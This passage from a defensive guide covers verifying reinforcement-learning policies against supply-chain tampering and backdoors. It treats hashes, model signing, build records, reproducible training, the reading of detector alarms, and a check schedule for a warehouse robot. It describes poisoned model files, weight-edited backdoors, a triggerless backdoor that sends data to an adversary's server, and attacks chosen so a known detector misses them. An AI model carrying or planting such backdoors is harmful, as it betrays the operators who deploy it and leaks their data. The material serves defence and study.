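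The registry should identify a policy by its hash, because a name can point to different files at different times. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a campaign that exploited this. The attackers hid a malicious program in language-model files and later altered the files so that the model would print the command to unpack the program. A team that approved one of these models by name and later downloaded it again could have received the altered version.

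### Early checks or a late one

The main argument for checking last is that an early check can't detect later tampering. InfrectroRL, for example, edits the weights after training, so a model file could contain a backdoor even if the team's training records are flawless.

Later training can also make a backdoor easier to find. In the triggerless version that Lai and colleagues tested, reinforcement learning by an honest trainer raised the share of responses that contacted the adversary's server from at most 0.2% to at least 13% on new prompts. At those rates, a tester would need about 1,500 responses before that training, and 22 afterwards, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one contact.

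One argument for checking early is that tests on finished policies are weak. If the adversary did the original training, the assessor has no clean version to compare against and must search for an unknown trigger. A late check also may not identify the source of the backdoor. A team that rejects a policy and retrains with the same malicious buffer will get another backdoored policy, as Vyas and colleagues showed with TrojanentRL.

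Some evidence also has to be collected during training. The team can test a finished policy again next year with a better detector, but it cannot go back and log the rewards separately. Some of the harm may occur during training too. Lai and colleagues point out that their models would already have sent the server much of the training data by the time they used it often enough for anyone to notice.

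A team that trains its own policy should put most of its effort into early checks, because engineers can read code and logs much more easily than weights. It still needs a late check in case someone tampered with the file after training, and comparing hashes takes very little time. A buyer of a finished policy can't observe its training, so the buyer should test the file, choose the supplier carefully, and ask for the training records and the original critic before paying.

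### How signatures work

A digital signature gives the user a trustworthy reference hash by tying the hash to whoever released the file. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for models. The process has four steps:

1. The producer's software calculates a hash of every file in the release, such as the weights and the settings, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
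2. The software signs the manifest with a private key.
3. The user decides whether to trust the signer, then checks the signature with the matching public key.
4. The user's software recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry coalition CoSAI, recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. Anyone who later fine-tunes or converts the model should sign the new version, and users should verify the signature just before loading the file.

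NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. Kaggle, a site that hosts models and datasets, creates a signature when someone uploads a model, as Maruseac explains in the OpenSSF podcast. That signature can reveal tampering after the upload but not tampering between training and upload.

Signed statements can also record how someone made a model or how it scored on a test. In July 2026, OpenSSF was still working on a single file format that would hold these statements together with the signature. Until that format is ready, a team that wants to link a converted policy to its original and its test results may have to manage several signed files.

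### Build records

A signature identifies the signer but not how the signer made the file. For that, the user needs a build record, which lists who built the file, the process they used and the main inputs. SLSA's *Build* guidelines define three levels of protection:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A build record exists | Against mistakes, since the record is easy to forge |
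| 2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys away from the build steps | Against tampering during the build |

Google (2023) proposed using SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) for machine learning, arguing that a signature "cannot answer every question" about a model. If the training run is treated as the build, the SLSA record could list the code, the data and the starting checkpoint. At level 3, an insider would find it hard to interfere with a colleague's run or forge its record.

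A SLSA level applies to one build, not to the components that went into it. SLSA justifies this on practical grounds, saying that if every component had to reach the same level first, teams would have to start with the least risky parts. But a team that trained with a malicious buffer on a level 3 platform would get an accurate, correctly signed record of how it made a backdoored policy. SLSA also does not address producers who release malicious software on purpose.

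Attackers have already published malicious software with valid build records. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that on May 11, 2026, attackers used the release system of TanStack, a maker of web development tools, to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages. According to SC Media's *‘Mini’ Shai-Hulud attack compromises hundreds of npm, PyPI packages*, the attackers hijacked valid login tokens, so the malicious packages carried level 3 build records and would have passed standard signature checks. The wider attack also compromised packages from the AI company Mistral.

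A valid signature doesn't prove that a policy has no backdoor, because the publisher could have tampered with the policy before signing it or signed a backdoored policy without knowing it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly warns that hashes and signatures verify a file only against its source and do not cover changes made before publication.

### Repeating the training

A team can also repeat the training run and check whether the resulting file is identical. SLSA calls a build "reproducible" if the same inputs always give an identical output, and "verified reproducible" if two or more independent platforms confirm the result. If an independent rerun produces an identical policy, it is very unlikely that someone altered the weights after the first run or interfered with only one of the two platforms.

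Rerunning training to check for tampering is difficult in reinforcement learning because a policy's actions determine what it experiences next. A tiny rounding difference between two graphics cards can change one action, and the two runs may then diverge. Fixing the random seeds, software versions and hardware helps, but a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering unless the team has already shown that reruns without tampering match. The second run may also cost as much as the first.

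If two training runs use the same malicious simulator, both can produce the same backdoor, so matching results don't show that the inputs are safe. Rerunning file conversion is more practical than rerunning training because it is usually quick and doesn't require collecting new experience.

### What an alarm means

A hash comparison gives almost no false alarms, because a mismatch means the files differ, even if the reason is innocent. A backdoor detector can be wrong in both directions, and the meaning of its result depends on how common backdoors are among the policies it tests. If a share $p$ of policies have backdoors, and the detector flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of clean policies, then

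$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored policies and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 policies from a fairly trusted source, where 1% have backdoors, and 10,000 from an untrusted source, where 20% do. All these rates are invented.

| | Trusted source (1%) | Untrusted source (20%) |
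|---|---|---|
| Backdoored policies | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 1,800 |
| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 15% | 82% |
| Backdoored policies that pass | 10 of 9,415 (0.1%) | 200 of 7,800 (2.6%) |

Most alarms are correct for the untrusted source but false for the trusted one, so an alarm about a policy from the trusted source should lead to further investigation, not an accusation. A policy from the untrusted source that passes the test is still more likely to have a backdoor (2.6%) than an untested policy from the trusted source (1%).

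Whether a 2.6% probability of a backdoor is acceptable depends on how much deploying a backdoored policy would cost compared with replacing it. If deploying it would cost 100 times as much, replacement has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of a backdoor exceeds 1%, so the buyer in this example should reject the untrusted policy even though it passed.

If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the policy from the trusted source, the probability of a backdoor would rise from 15% to 77%, provided the two detectors make independent mistakes. Their mistakes might not be independent, since a natural trojan could set off both. Detectors can also fail on the same attacks, as BIRD and SHINE did when neither could repair policies altered with InfrectroRL. An adversary who knows which detector a buyer uses can choose an attack that it misses, and passing the check then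 provides little or no reassurance.

Nobody knows what fraction of policies are backdoored. The November scan of Hugging Face that Düzgün describes found about one malicious model per 650,000 repositories, but it checked for hidden malware and malicious instructions, not learned backdoors. If backdoored policies were equally rare, only about one in 36,000 of the example detector's alarms would be correct. A robot operator has to estimate the rate from the threat model instead, and should try several values to see whether the decision changes.

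### A schedule for the warehouse robot

The warehouse operator downloads a navigation policy, fine-tunes it in a downloaded simulator and sends it to a contractor for conversion. The table gives a schedule of checks for that policy.

| Point | Checks | Continue if | Repeat after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Verify the policy's signature, and check the simulator and library against trusted hashes and security advisories | Everything matches and the operator has reason to trust the publisher | A new download, or an advisory about a component |
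| During fine-tuning | Compare separate logs of rewards and actions, and verify each checkpoint before a restart | The logs agree and the team has explained any abnormal sharpness | Any further training |
| After conversion | Repeat the conversion in-house, then test the converted file, including in a second simulator | The converted files match and the tests find no trigger | Any change to the weights, or a new camera |
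| At installation | Recalculate the hash on the robot | It matches the tested file | Every installation or update |

If the signature check fails at the first point, the operator can discard the file and get another copy from the publisher without finding out who altered it. An unknown publisher is a harder problem, because a valid signature shows only that the file came from that publisher. If the operator thinks the chance of a backdoor is close to 20% or higher, it should choose another policy or train its own.

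If the reward logs disagree during fine-tuning and the team's settings do not explain the difference, the operator should stop the run, replace the suspect component, and return to the last version of the policy saved before that component entered the project. Restarting from the latest checkpoint could preserve the backdoor.

If the converted files differ, the operator should first check that both conversions used the same tools and settings. If they did, the operator can use its own version and ask the contractor to explain the difference.

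If a test finds a possible trigger in the converted policy, the operator can show the same trigger to the original download and to the fine-tuned file. The results point to where the problem began:

- If the download responds, the problem existed before the operator received it.
- If only the fine-tuned and converted files respond, the likely sources are the simulator, the library or someone in-house.
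- If only the converted file responds, the conversion is the likely cause.

This comparison requires the operator to keep every version. It can also mislead, because fine-tuning may have strengthened a backdoor that was too weak to notice in the downloaded policy. In any of these cases, the operator should not use the policy until they have explained or removed the response.

How much of the schedule the operator has to repeat depends on what happens later. If an advisory reports malicious code in the simulator version the operator used, the operator has to replace the simulator and repeat the fine-tuning and every later check. A new camera leaves the weights unchanged but alters what the policy observes, so the operator should repeat the behavioural tests. Installing the same tested file on a second identical robot requires only the hash check.
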